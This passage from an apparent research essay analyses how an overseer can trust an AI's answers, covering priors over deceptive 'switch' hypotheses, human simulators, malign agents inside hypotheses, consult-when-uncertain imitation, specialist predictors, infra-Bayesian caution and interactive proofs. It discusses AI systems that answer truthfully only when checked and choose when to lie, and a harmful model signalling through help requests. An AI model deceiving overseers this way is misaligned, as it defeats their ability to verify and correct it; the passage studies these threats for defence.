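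The total weight of all later dates falls far more slowly. For example, suppose the overseer gives "never switches" a weight of 1 and a switch at question t a weight of 1/(t × (log₂ t)²), starting from t = 2. The switch weights also add up to about 1, so the overseer starts at roughly even odds on whether the AI ever switches. The table shows the overseer's beliefs after a series of clean checks.

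| Clean checks | Probability of a switch at the next question | Probability of a switch at some later question |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | 6.5% |
| 1 million | about 1 in 400 million | 3.4% |
| 1 trillion | about 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1.7% |

Multiplying the number of checks by a million only halves the probability that the AI will ever switch. The overseer can therefore be extremely confident in the next answer and still have real doubt about whether every future answer can be trusted.

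With Solomonoff's weights, the decline is even slower. Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions, so a switch on such a date keeps its weight through any number of checks that people could carry out. Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, considers how far along the whole numbers one must go before the combined weight of the rest is less than 2⁻ⁿ. As n increases, that distance grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

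The combined weight of the later dates therefore shrinks more slowly than any computable sequence that falls steadily to zero. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) gives a related result. For any computable weights on the dates with a finite sum, the weight left on later dates is at most a constant times the weight that Solomonoff's scheme leaves there. If the AI never switches, the overseer does approach certainty that it never will, but no calculation can give a date by which the remaining doubt will have fallen below, say, one in a million.

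### A switch that checks cannot reveal

A switch can also depend on the type of question rather than on a date. The rule "Answer truthfully if the overseer can check the answer, and otherwise falsely" has to specify which questions are checkable, which takes some fixed number of bits, c.

If c is 20, the odds that the AI has this switch rather than always being truthful start at about 1 to a million. Clean checks never change those odds, but they do rule out a switch that depends on the date once that date passes without an error.

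Odds of a million to one would satisfy many overseers, so the size of c matters. It could be large if "checkable" has to cover every laboratory method, reference book and expert available to the overseer. It could be small if the AI already estimates how easily people can check its answers, perhaps to decide how much explanation to give, because the extra description would then only have to refer to that estimate. With c = 3, the odds would be only 8 to 1.

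There may also be many such switches. An AI could be wrong on uncheckable questions about medicine, its own plans, or anything after a certain year. Each switch adds its own amount of complexity to the program. The overseer's doubt about an unchecked answer is the sum of the weights of all the programs that get that answer wrong.

### Whether honesty is the shorter program

The human simulator follows one procedure for every question, so it needs no switch. The overseer therefore can't assume that the simulator's program is longer than the honest answerer's.

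If both programs share a model of the world, their lengths differ only because of the last step. The honest answerer needs bits to translate the model's contents into ordinary language, and the simulator needs bits to find the model's prediction of what a person would believe.

There are two main reasons to expect an honest program to be shorter than one that predicts what a person would believe. First, people forget, get bored and misread evidence in many particular ways, and the predicting program has to reproduce all of this, while the honest program doesn't. Second, the honest program may need fewer steps, because it reads a fact directly from the world model. The predicting program has to work out which evidence a person would see and then what the person would conclude from it.

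However, translation takes more bits the more the AI's concepts differ from people's. Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that as AI systems become more capable, their concepts may move further from human ones, making honest translation longer, while the human that the simulator has to predict stays the same. They consider penalties for long or slow programs, and describe situations in which either penalty would favour the simulator.

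Mistakes in the training data also make an honest program longer. Suppose a developer wants a program to match 1,000 yes-or-no labels exactly, and ten of the labels are false because people made predictable mistakes. An honest program has to store which ten to reverse. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten items from 1,000, so this takes about 78 bits. A program that predicts people's answers matches the ten false labels without storing a list.

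Penalizing programs for running time has a limited effect. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a version of complexity, due to Leonid Levin, that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. If a simulator took a thousand times as long as an honest program, its penalty would be only about 10 bits larger.

These arguments don't settle which hypothesis is simpler, but the difference in complexity is probably large. Programs this complex could easily differ by hundreds of bits, and a difference of 100 bits means odds of about 10³⁰ to 1. A simplicity prior would therefore make the overseer almost certain of whichever hypothesis is simpler.

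### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A fixed translator program can convert programs from one language to another, so changing the language alters each length by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the choice of language therefore changes the total number of prediction errors only by a constant. That constant can still be large. If the shortest program in some language has more than m bits, the theory doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors in the first m predictions.

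If a bad choice of language favours a hypothesis that gets checked questions wrong, its errors eventually outweigh that advantage. But no number of checks can change the odds between hypotheses that agree on every checked question. Suppose the honest answerer takes 1,000 bits to describe in one language and the human simulator takes 1,020, so honesty is favoured by about a million to one. A second language has a built-in command for predicting people, which shortens the simulator to 980 bits and leaves the honest answerer at 1,000. The same record now favours the simulator by about a million to one.

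Hutter suggests measuring complexity relative to everything scientists already know, by giving the program that knowledge as an extra input. Predictions then depend less on which reasonable language is chosen. This only partly solves the overseer's problem, because scientific knowledge includes a lot about human psychology as well as the rest of the world, and could shorten either program.

The language matters even more if a system uses its beliefs to decide what to do. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts the results of its actions with a form of Solomonoff induction and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. They show that for any computable policy, some choice of language makes AIXI follow that policy almost regardless of its experience.

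The construction uses an imaginary environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever if the agent ever departs from it. Leike and Hutter give this environment a prior weight of ½ and the usual mixture of all environments a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. As long as the agent follows π, the two make identical predictions, so their relative weights don't change.

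With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the agent stays 99% sure that any departure from π would be disastrous. It values a departure at less than 0.01, so it keeps following π whenever it expects π to earn more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The agent could discover its mistake with a single experiment, but it believes the experiment is too dangerous to try.

An overseer could get stuck in the same way if it believed, for example, that an audit would ruin its relationship with a supplier. It would never audit, so it would never find out whether the belief was true. The languages in the proof are contrived, but Leike and Hutter know of no accepted way to single out a natural one. As a remedy, they mention extra exploration, in which the agent sometimes tries actions that look poor. For an overseer, that could mean checking a fixed share of answers at random, whatever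 it currently believes.

### Separating values from errors

Simplicity is also limited as a guide to what someone wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann split any behaviour into a reward function, which records what the agent values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. A chess player who gives away their queen may want to win but plan badly, or may want to lose and plan well.

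Many pairs of planner and reward produce exactly the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be:

- The agent plans perfectly, and its only value is to do exactly what it does.
- The agent has no values, and its planner simply produces the behaviour.
- The agent values the opposite of what the perfect planner in the first pair values, and always picks the worst action by its own standards.

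Each of these requires a description of the behaviour plus a small fixed number of bits. The pair we would consider correct has to specify both what the person values and how they go wrong, which is more information than the behaviour alone contains. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be more complex than the absurd pairs, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

The argument also applies to the overseer's own findings. An AI trying to learn from them what the overseer wants could explain them in two ways: the overseer wants true answers and is sometimes fooled, or wants convincing answers and judges them perfectly. Both explanations fit every finding, including the mistaken ones, and an AI that adopts the second becomes a human simulator.

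Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs further assumptions about which behaviour counts as an error. Most people make such assumptions about each other without noticing, for example that someone who sells a house for a tenth of its value didn't mean to. The argument considers only behaviour, so information about how a mind reaches its decisions might also help.

### Hypotheses with aims of their own

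Because Solomonoff induction considers every program, some of its hypotheses may contain agents that choose their predictions for a purpose. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in 2016. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings might evolve. Some of these beings might work out that people elsewhere use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. They could then write out accurate predictions of those people's data somewhere in their own universe, until a false prediction would benefit them.

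The program for this hypothesis has to specify the laws of the simulated universe and the place where the predictions appear, while the program for the ordinary hypothesis has to specify the laws of our universe and the place where the overseer's data appear. The beings could choose a place with a very short description, so their program isn't obviously longer.

An agent of this kind would also not need to store a switch date. A program that switches at an arbitrary point near question one million has to store that number, which adds 20 bits or more to its length. An agent with an aim works out the best time to deceive from its situation. That makes a deliberate betrayal simpler than a random one at the same moment.

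One obvious weakness of the scenario is that it requires a vast amount of computation, although Levin's measure would add only about 100 bits for 10³⁰ times as many steps. Another is that it concerns an ideal method that nobody can run. The same concern arises more concretely if a developer searches for programs that predict well and finds one that pursues a goal. Good predictions show that the program is capable, but not why it predicts well.

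### Letting people choose the prior

If the prior determines the answers outside the record, people might do better to choose it deliberately than to accept the one built into a programming language or a neural network. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version of Christiano's proposal for doing this.

Its main example is a program that has to identify dog breeds. In the labelled photographs, every husky stands on snow. A neural network could learn that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, or that a picture with many white pixels at the bottom shows a husky. Both rules fit all the labelled photographs. A person would find the white-pixel rule implausible, but nothing in particular stops the network from learning it, and a network that does may fail on photographs of huskies on grass.

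The proposal has the computer search for a set of written instructions, Z, instead of learning the labels directly. It looks for the Z with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over the labelled examples.

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions Z. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who believed the instructions would give label y to photograph x. Networks learn to predict both judgements because people could not make enough of them. People then use the best instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a network learns from that sample to label the rest.

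If a person considers the wolf-like description a thousand times more plausible than the white-pixel rule, it stays a thousand times more probable after Bayes' rule is applied with that human prior, because both explain the labelled photographs equally well. The network never has to extend its own patterns from snow to grass. People decide how the instructions apply to the grass photographs, and the network only imitates them on photographs drawn from the same pool.

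An overseer could use the method to apply what an AI has learned to uncheckable questions. Z would contain the facts and theories that best explain the data, and people would use it to answer those questions. The post presents this as a way to avoid an AI that gives only human-like answers when it has learned enough to give better ones.

Z would have to hold everything useful that a network could learn, in a form people can understand, which may take an impossibly long text. One alternative is to make Z a neural network with notes on what each part does, but a note could be wrong. If it described a snow detector as a husky detector, the network would do equally well on the labelled photographs, so a person would have to catch the mistake by noticing that ears, fur and tail have no effect on the result. The post describes the method as closer to a research proposal than to an algorithm.

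Even if the method works, it guarantees quality only on average, because a random sample of labelled examples can miss rare catastrophic answers. The human prior can also be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether. And the search for Z relies on neural networks, so if those networks have dangerous tendencies, they might corrupt the instructions meant to replace them.

### Consulting the overseer when hypotheses disagree

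Another response is to keep several leading hypotheses and act only where they agree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this to a program that imitates a person, called the demonstrator. The program keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act.

At each step, the program ranks the models by probability. It keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer sets. The program's chance of taking each action is the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

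For example, suppose one model gives a 70% probability that the demonstrator will answer "yes", and another gives 50%. The lowest figures are 50% for "yes" and 30% for "no", so the program answers by itself 80% of the time and asks the demonstrator 20% of the time. The method guards against hypotheses with aims of their own because a single model can block an action by giving it a probability of zero. If even one accurate and harmless model stays on the list, the others can't make the program do something the demonstrator would never do.

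Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, the probability is at least 99%. They also limit how often the program asks for help. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

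where |A| is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so the program asks less and less often, although it may never stop. If θ fell as 1/√t, for instance, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the program would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would go on asking.

The limit is far too loose to predict what happens in practice. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the clients leave if they notice the wrong pattern of recommendations. There were 531,441 possible models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the program asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or in about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that called for a recommendation. With equal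 prior weights, the formula's limit would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

Cohen and colleagues describe a situation in which the worst case is a real concern. Suppose many models each differ from the true one at a single step, and no two differ at the same step. Each step then rules out only one model, so the probability of the true one hardly rises. Models that each switch at a different date have the same structure.

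The main assumption is realizability, which the authors accept is often unrealistic, since no computer model of a person is perfect. The designer also has to set α well below w without knowing w, and the authors have no general advice on estimating w.

In an online exchange with Cohen, a critic argued that the protection could fail without realizability. Suppose the program imitates a woman named Sally. One harmless model correctly predicts her feelings about flowers, and a harmful one correctly predicts her tastes in butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important to her, the harmless model predicts her less well and falls in the ranking. If this happens to every harmless model, only harmful ones remain at the top, and they can agree on a disastrous action.

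A model can drop out of consideration quickly. If it gives half as much probability as its rivals to each of 17 observed actions, it falls behind by a factor of about 131,000, which is enough to exclude it when α is 1 in 100,000. If no model is exactly right, the lead can also keep changing, so a good model may not stay near the top.

Cohen replied that a lack of knowledge should affect harmless and harmful models alike. If a harmful model is right about butter, some harmless model should be too, and the result depends on each group's total weight. He conceded that a program that searches only part of the space of models might miss the harmless one. He also suggested that an intelligent system could generate new models that combine what two earlier ones got right, so one gap in a good model's knowledge need not eliminate it.

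The two also disagreed about how much computation the approach would need. The critic expected a program with N models to be N times slower to train and run, and thought N might have to be very large, because training one network repeatedly could produce the same flaw every time. Cohen considered extracting a varied set of models from a neural network an open research problem, and thought it too early to assume it was impossible.

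The critic also thought the requests for help could be dangerous, because a harmful model could disagree at a chosen moment and use the resulting request as a signal. Cohen answered that the model would have to make a wrong prediction to do this, and would lose its place. Choosing one moment out of about a million conveys only 20 bits, which he thought was too little to cause a catastrophe. The critic thought a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any channel.

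Even if the list includes the true model, the method can teach a program only what the demonstrator would do. If the demonstrator is an overseer who answers questions, the program gets the overseer's opinion each time it asks for help, and that opinion may be wrong. A program that imitates the overseer perfectly is therefore a human simulator on questions that can't be checked.

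## Hypotheses that cover only some questions

Cohen and colleagues' protection against harmful models works only if the program's list includes a true model of the person it imitates. An overseer is unlikely to list a true model of an AI cleverer than itself. It can easily state the hypothesis "the AI is always right". But if the AI is sometimes wrong, the exact pattern of its errors depends on workings that the overseer can't reproduce, so any complete description the overseer writes is likely to be false somewhere. A hypothesis that covers only some questions, such as "its arithmetic is right", might still be exactly true.

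A partial hypothesis contains claims about only some questions, the ones it covers. Human experts often have knowledge of this kind. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* considers tasks that span several fields when each expert knows only one. A cardiologist who can't judge the AI's whole answer may still be able to rule out one of the options.

### When no hypothesis is exactly true

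*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives a general reason to expect this problem. A reasoner can't hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the reasoner itself has. Suppose Omega, a powerful predictor, has a perfect model of Bob. Bob can't also have a perfect model of Omega, because it would include Omega's model of Bob and so give Bob a perfect model of himself. An overseer is in Bob's position if its AI can predict what the overseer will believe.

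A commenter on the post objects that a learner can sometimes identify a program it could never run. The commenter's example uses two programs that take a set of points, some of them joined by lines. The first finds the size of the largest group in which every point is joined to every other, and the second finds the size of the largest group in which no two points are joined. Both programs become extremely slow as the number of points grows. But a learner who knows that it faces one of them can enter 100 points, all joined to each other, and the first program will give 100 while the second will give 1. The person who replied accepts the example but calls such cases rare, and considers it extremely implausible that people could write down a learnable list of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the real universe.

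If an overseer's hypotheses do not include the true one, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be badly wrong. Hidden variables matter most here because an AI's honesty is one of them.

A sequence from Gelb's post shows how far beliefs can swing. It has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, with each run twice as long as the last. Suppose an AI's right and wrong answers follow this pattern, and the overseer considers only two hypotheses: each answer is independently right with probability 90%, or with probability 10%. Each right answer multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 9, and each wrong one divides them by 9. After 31 answers, 21 of them right, the odds are about 31 billion to 1 that the AI is usually right. The next 32 answers are all wrong, and the odds become about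 10²⁰ to 1 that it is usually wrong.

Laplace's rule does little better. Its estimate of the AI's success rate swings between about one third and two thirds, and its best guess is wrong for roughly the first third of every run. An overseer who expected each answer to turn out like the last one would make only about 20 mistakes in the first million questions, but neither list of hypotheses includes that rule.

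### Predictors that can abstain

*Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) shows how to combine specialists, which are predictors that each cover only some questions. A specialist is called awake when it predicts and asleep when it abstains. In a program that sorts news articles, for example, one specialist might predict only when an article contains the word "election".

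For the overseer, each specialist is a partial hypothesis that gives a probability that the AI's answer is right. With N specialists, each starts with a weight of 1/N. The overseer then does the following for each question:

1. It averages the predictions of the specialists that are awake, in proportion to their weights.
2. It checks the answer and multiplies the weight of each awake specialist by qᵢ/q, where qᵢ is the probability that the specialist gave to the actual finding and q is the probability that the overseer gave to it.
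3. It leaves the weights of sleeping specialists unchanged.

Suppose two specialists with equal weights are awake and give probabilities of 90% and 50% that the answer is right. The overseer then predicts 70%. If the answer is right, the first specialist's weight is multiplied by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and the second's by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. *Sleeping Experts*, a set of slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, explains the treatment of sleepers by letting a sleeping expert follow the ones that are awake. Its qᵢ then equals q, so its weight stays the same.

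The guarantee limits the overseer's logarithmic loss, the sum of ln(1/q), and follows from the weights. A specialist's weight starts at 1/N and can't exceed 1, so the ratios qᵢ/q from all its awake rounds multiply to at most N. Taking logarithms gives

overseer's loss on those rounds ≤ specialist's loss on those rounds + ln N.

This holds for every specialist at once, whatever the order of the questions. Suppose one of 1,024 specialists predicts with certainty that the AI's arithmetic is right, and the arithmetic is always right. The limit for arithmetic is then the same as for 1,024 equally weighted complete rules, so there can be at most one correct sum that the overseer is 99% sure is wrong. The AI's behaviour on other questions doesn't affect this limit. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) proves separate guarantees for each specialist under other measures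 of loss too.

Several narrow specialists can also cover all the questions between them. Suppose ten of 1,000 specialists never err, and exactly one of the ten is awake on each question. Freund and colleagues' theorem then limits the overseer's total loss over all questions to 10 × ln 100, or about 46, so the overseer can be 99% sure of the wrong result at most ten times.

Blum (1997), in *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, tested a similar method on a calendar assistant that predicted details such as a meeting's location. The program created one specialist for each pair of facts that had occurred together, such as "the event is a meeting" and "the other person is a graduate student". Whenever both facts held, the specialist predicted the most common outcome of the last five such occasions. On 1,685 events from one professor's calendar, the method predicted the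 location correctly 75% of the time, compared with 64% for the existing system. In the version with the most features, 59,731 specialists existed by the last event, but only 561 of them made a prediction about it.

Blum's program halved a specialist's weight after a wrong prediction. It multiplied the weight by 3/2 after a right one, but only if the overall vote had been wrong. When Blum rewarded every right prediction instead, performance fell. A high weight therefore shows that a specialist was right when the overall vote was wrong, not that it was accurate in general. The same specialist would have had a different weight if the other specialists had been different.

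In Freund and colleagues' method, a specialist's weight has no effect on a question that only it covers. The overseer's average is then just that specialist's prediction, even if earlier failures have cut its weight to one in a million. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which is only that the overseer will do about as well as each specialist. To avoid following a specialist with a poor record, the overseer has to add another that covers the same question and makes a less confident prediction.

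### Ten checked answers and one unchecked

Suppose an overseer has checked ten of an AI's answers and found them all correct. Questions 1 to 4 were arithmetic, and questions 5 to 10 asked for drug doses that appear in a manual. Question 11 asks what dose of a drug is safe for newborns. The AI gives a number, but nobody can ethically test the drug on newborns.

The overseer considers four partial hypotheses and starts with a weight of 25% on each. The table shows the results of Freund and colleagues' method.

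| Hypothesis | Checked questions covered | Probability of "right" on those questions | Weight after ten checks | Probability of "right" on question 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: "Its arithmetic is right" | 1–4 | 99% | 25% | silent |
| Numbers: "Any number it gives is right" | 1–10 | 99% | 37% | 99% |
| Manual: "Its doses are right if they are in the manual and wrong if they aren't" | 5–10 | 99% | 37% | 1% |
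| Guesswork: "Its doses are right half the time" | 5–10 | 50% | 0.6% | 50% |

The overseer's prediction for question 11 is 50%, exactly what it was before the ten checks.

Three of the hypotheses cover question 11, but the overseer has never tested any of them on a dose outside the manual. The overseer has tested the arithmetic hypothesis on the kind of question it covers, but question 11 is not of that kind.

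Numbers and Manual both have perfect records, and the guarantee applies equally to both, but they contradict each other about question 11. They made the same predictions about every checked dose, so their weights rose together, and checking a thousand more doses from the manual would not favor one over the other.

If the overseer had never thought of Manual and had used only the other three hypotheses, its prediction for question 11 would have risen from 74.5% to 98%. Numbers would have gained its advantage over Guesswork from six doses that anyone could look up, and that advantage would then have raised the prediction for a dose that nobody can check. Nothing in the record shows that the AI's skill carries over from one kind of dose to the other. That assumption is built into Numbers, which is a single claim about both.

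The size of the effect also depends on how the overseer divides its doubts. Suppose it replaces Guesswork with two narrower hypotheses: one that the AI guesses doses in the manual, and one that it guesses doses outside the manual. The second keeps its full starting weight because none of the checks tested it. The prediction for question 11 again starts at 74.5%, but the same ten checks now raise it only to 82%.

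### Predicting a set of outcomes

An overseer who uses weighted averages has to give a probability whenever at least one specialist is awake. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) instead lets both hypotheses and predictions name a set of possible outcomes. In one of her examples, physics and a moving car's design limit where the car can be a moment from now, but they don't determine what the driver will do. A hypothesis can therefore rule out some positions and leave the rest open, without assuming anything about the driver.

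Each hypothesis h assigns to a question x a set h(x) of the outcomes that it allows. The learner predicts a set α and then sees the actual outcome y. If h* is the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if the actual outcome is not in its set. It makes an underconfidence mistake if its set includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out.

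For the overseer, the possible outcomes are "right" and "wrong". A hypothesis allows only one of them on a question it covers, and both on a question it doesn't cover. An overseer that always predicted "either" would never be overconfident, but if the AI's arithmetic is guaranteed to be right, the overseer would be underconfident on every arithmetic question. It would not find out about these mistakes, because it sees only the outcome and not which outcomes the true hypothesis allows.

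Kosoy proves that if the learner uses the best method, its worst-case number of mistakes in N questions can behave in only three ways. Depending on the hypothesis class, the number stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or equals N.

Suppose the AI is always right about one of 1,024 topics and may be right or wrong about the others. The overseer has 1,024 hypotheses, one for each topic that could be the reliable one, and can be forced to make 1,023 mistakes. With any 1,024 complete rules, halving makes at most ten. The difference arises because an answer can't contradict a hypothesis that allows both outcomes on that question. A right answer about topic 5 rules out nothing, and a wrong one rules out only the hypothesis that topic 5 is the reliable one.

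If there is no limit to the number of topics, the mistakes grow roughly as the square root of the number of questions. For a million questions, the overseer could predict "either" on each topic until the AI has given 1,000 right answers about it and none wrong, then predict "right". The overseer makes at most 1,000 underconfidence mistakes, all on the reliable topic. Each overconfidence mistake comes after 1,000 right answers on some other topic, so there can be fewer than 1,000 such mistakes in a million questions. The total is therefore below 2,000, and Kosoy's lower bound shows that no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than 1,000.

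The number of mistakes equals N if the class includes every possible pattern of right and wrong answers, because past answers then give no information about new ones. Kosoy also shows that apple tasting is essentially a special case of her problem, with exactly the same mistake bounds.

The theory still assumes that the class includes a true hypothesis. Kosoy leaves open the case where it doesn't, and reports that early attempts suggest the usual methods don't work there. But a true partial hypothesis is much easier to find than a true complete one. For example, a single wrong answer to an easy question about newborns makes the rule "right up to difficulty 700" false, while a hypothesis that covers only topic 5, and says the AI is right about it, stays true however the AI behaves on other topics.

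Even with unlimited data, the overseer may never learn exactly what the true hypothesis allows. Kosoy notes that an opponent can avoid some of the permitted outcomes forever. If an AI is free to give false legal advice but hasn't yet done so, its record looks the same as that of an AI whose legal advice is guaranteed to be true.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory that replaces the single probability distribution of a Bayesian reasoner with a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. For each action, the reasoner finds the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. It then chooses the action whose lowest expected reward is highest.

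Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) motivates this with a choice between two urns of coloured balls. Suppose correctly guessing the colour of the next ball pays $100. Urn I is known to be half red, so a bet on either colour is worth $50. The proportion in urn II is unknown. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour gives each a probability of 50% and values the urns equally, but people tend not to. If a reasoner believes only that between 40% and 60% of the balls in urn II are red, a bet on either colour is worth $40 in the worst case, so urn I is the better choice.

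The overseer can treat "its arithmetic is right at least 99% of the time" as a credal set. The set contains every distribution that satisfies this claim, however the AI behaves on other questions. Suppose acting on a right answer gains $100, acting on a wrong one loses $1,000, and ignoring the answer gains nothing. For arithmetic, the worst case is 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $89, so the overseer acts on the answer. For the newborn dose in question 11, the probability that the answer is right could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is a loss of $1,000, so the overseer ignores the answer.

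This overseer never trusts an answer merely because a broad hypothesis did well on easier questions. But it acts on an answer only when it can rule out that the answer's chance of being right is below about 91%, the level at which gains and losses balance. If arithmetic makes up a fifth of the next million answers, the overseer ignores the other 800,000, and it gives up $80 million if all of those are right.

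Gelb's post describes a bet in which this caution helps. Omega chooses one of two yes-or-no questions to ask, each equally likely to have either answer. A correct answer wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the player may refuse to bet. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance of being right and expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can predict both the true answers and Bob's, and if Bob would get either question wrong, Omega asks one he would get wrong. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average.

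Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Every bet loses money in the worst case, so she refuses to bet and breaks even. If a coin had chosen the question, her caution would have cost her 5 cents per round. Whether her caution is worth that cost depends on whether anything is selecting the questions on which the player will be wrong. An AI that wanted to mislead its overseer could do something similar by choosing when to lie.

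A reasoner can also learn which credal set is correct. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner who repeatedly chooses an action x. The true hypothesis h* gives a credal set h*(x) for each action, and an adversary picks the actual distribution from that set. The learner then sees the outcome. The value that the hypothesis promises is

V* = the highest value, over all actions x, of the lowest expected reward over all distributions in h*(x).

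Regret after T rounds is T × V* minus the learner's expected total reward. It therefore compares the learner with someone who knows the true partial hypothesis and plans for the worst case, not with someone who knows what the adversary will do.

Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simple method. The learner keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible for each action, and tries any action for which it has no guess yet. Once it has a guess for every action, it picks the one with the best worst case and repeats it for a block of n rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the guess, the learner enlarges the guess to include it. This happens only about log n times, and between these changes the learner falls short of V* by about 1/√n per round. Ignoring smaller factors, the regret over T rounds is at most n + T/√n, which is lowest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means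 blocks of 10,000 and a regret of the order of 10,000. Their main method reduces the regret to the order of √T, or 1,000. The loss per round tends to zero with both methods.

This learner is pessimistic about what the adversary will do but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It assumes that an action is safe until an outcome shows otherwise. This works well if every outcome is visible and no single loss is ruinous. An overseer using this method on uncheckable questions might act on the AI's answers and never receive the outcome that would correct the overseer's guess. To be safe there, the overseer would have to treat every hypothesis it can't rule out as possibly true, and so would go back to ignoring most of the AI's answers.

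### The case for partial hypotheses

Defenders of these methods argue that complete hypotheses are not a realistic alternative. Kosoy and Pathak give the example of two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against every member of the class may not itself be a member. If both players use such strategies, each faces an opponent outside the class it assumed. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem, and it could also arise between an overseer and an AI that learn about each other. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes avoiding it as one aim of infra-Bayesian research. Her programme's wider aim is to prove that AI safety methods work under clearly stated assumptions.

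When the true hypothesis is missing, the usual response is an agnostic guarantee, which compares the learner with the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that such guarantees are hard to get when a learner must choose actions as well as make predictions. With a finite class of strategies, regret can grow as the square root of the size of the class, which makes the guarantee useless for a very large class. Their own learner runs in polynomial time, so its computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The result covers only a narrow case, in which rewards and constraints are linear. Several small generalisations of it are NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists for them.

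A partial hypothesis can be useful even if it covers very little. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes hypotheses that include a recommended action for each situation and a guarantee about its result, but no claims about the other actions. "If you use the AI for tax calculations, at most 1 in 1,000 will be wrong" has this form. A company could rely on it without knowing how the AI would answer other questions.

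Partial hypotheses also let an overseer act without deciding whether the AI is an honest answerer or a human simulator. Both give correct answers to sums that people can check, so "its checkable arithmetic is right" is true either way. The overseer can use the AI for such sums while still doubting its honesty on questions where honesty matters. An overseer limited to complete hypotheses would have to divide its belief among full descriptions of the AI, all of which might be false.

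A sceptic could reply that hypotheses detailed enough to guide important decisions would be almost as hard to get right as complete ones. This objection is strongest for uncheckable questions. One partial hypothesis is that the AI is equally reliable whether or not anyone can check its answer, which leaves open how reliable it is and which answers are wrong. If this hypothesis were true, random checks would be informative about every question, but no check can confirm it.

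## Answers that come with arguments or proofs

So far the overseer has judged answers by the AI's record and ignored any reasons the AI gives for them, but some answers come with their own evidence. If an AI claims that 8,633 is not a prime number and gives the factors 89 and 97, anyone can multiply them and confirm the claim, even if all the AI's earlier answers were lies. The overseer then doesn't have to assume anything about how reliability carries over from one kind of question to another.

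Most evidence is less conclusive than a pair of factors, which a checker can confirm by multiplying them. Computer scientists have studied how much a weak checker can establish with help from a powerful source it doesn't trust, and some recent work allows for checkers who make mistakes.

### Interactive proofs

Suppose a colour-blind man has two socks that look identical to him, and an AI with a camera claims that they are different colours. He can test the claim by putting the socks behind his back, flipping a coin to decide whether to swap them, then showing them again and asking the AI whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the AI can answer correctly every time. If the socks are the same colour, it can only guess, so it is right with probability 1/2. A false claim survives 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

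In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim by answering its questions. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover, however clever or dishonest, can get a false claim accepted except with a small probability.

Soundness doesn't depend on the AI's motives or on how it behaved on other questions. An honest answerer and a human simulator would have the same chance of getting a false claim about the socks accepted. But one in a million is the chance that the man accepts a given false claim, not the chance that a claim he has accepted is false. If an AI made a million false claims about socks, he would accept about one of them.

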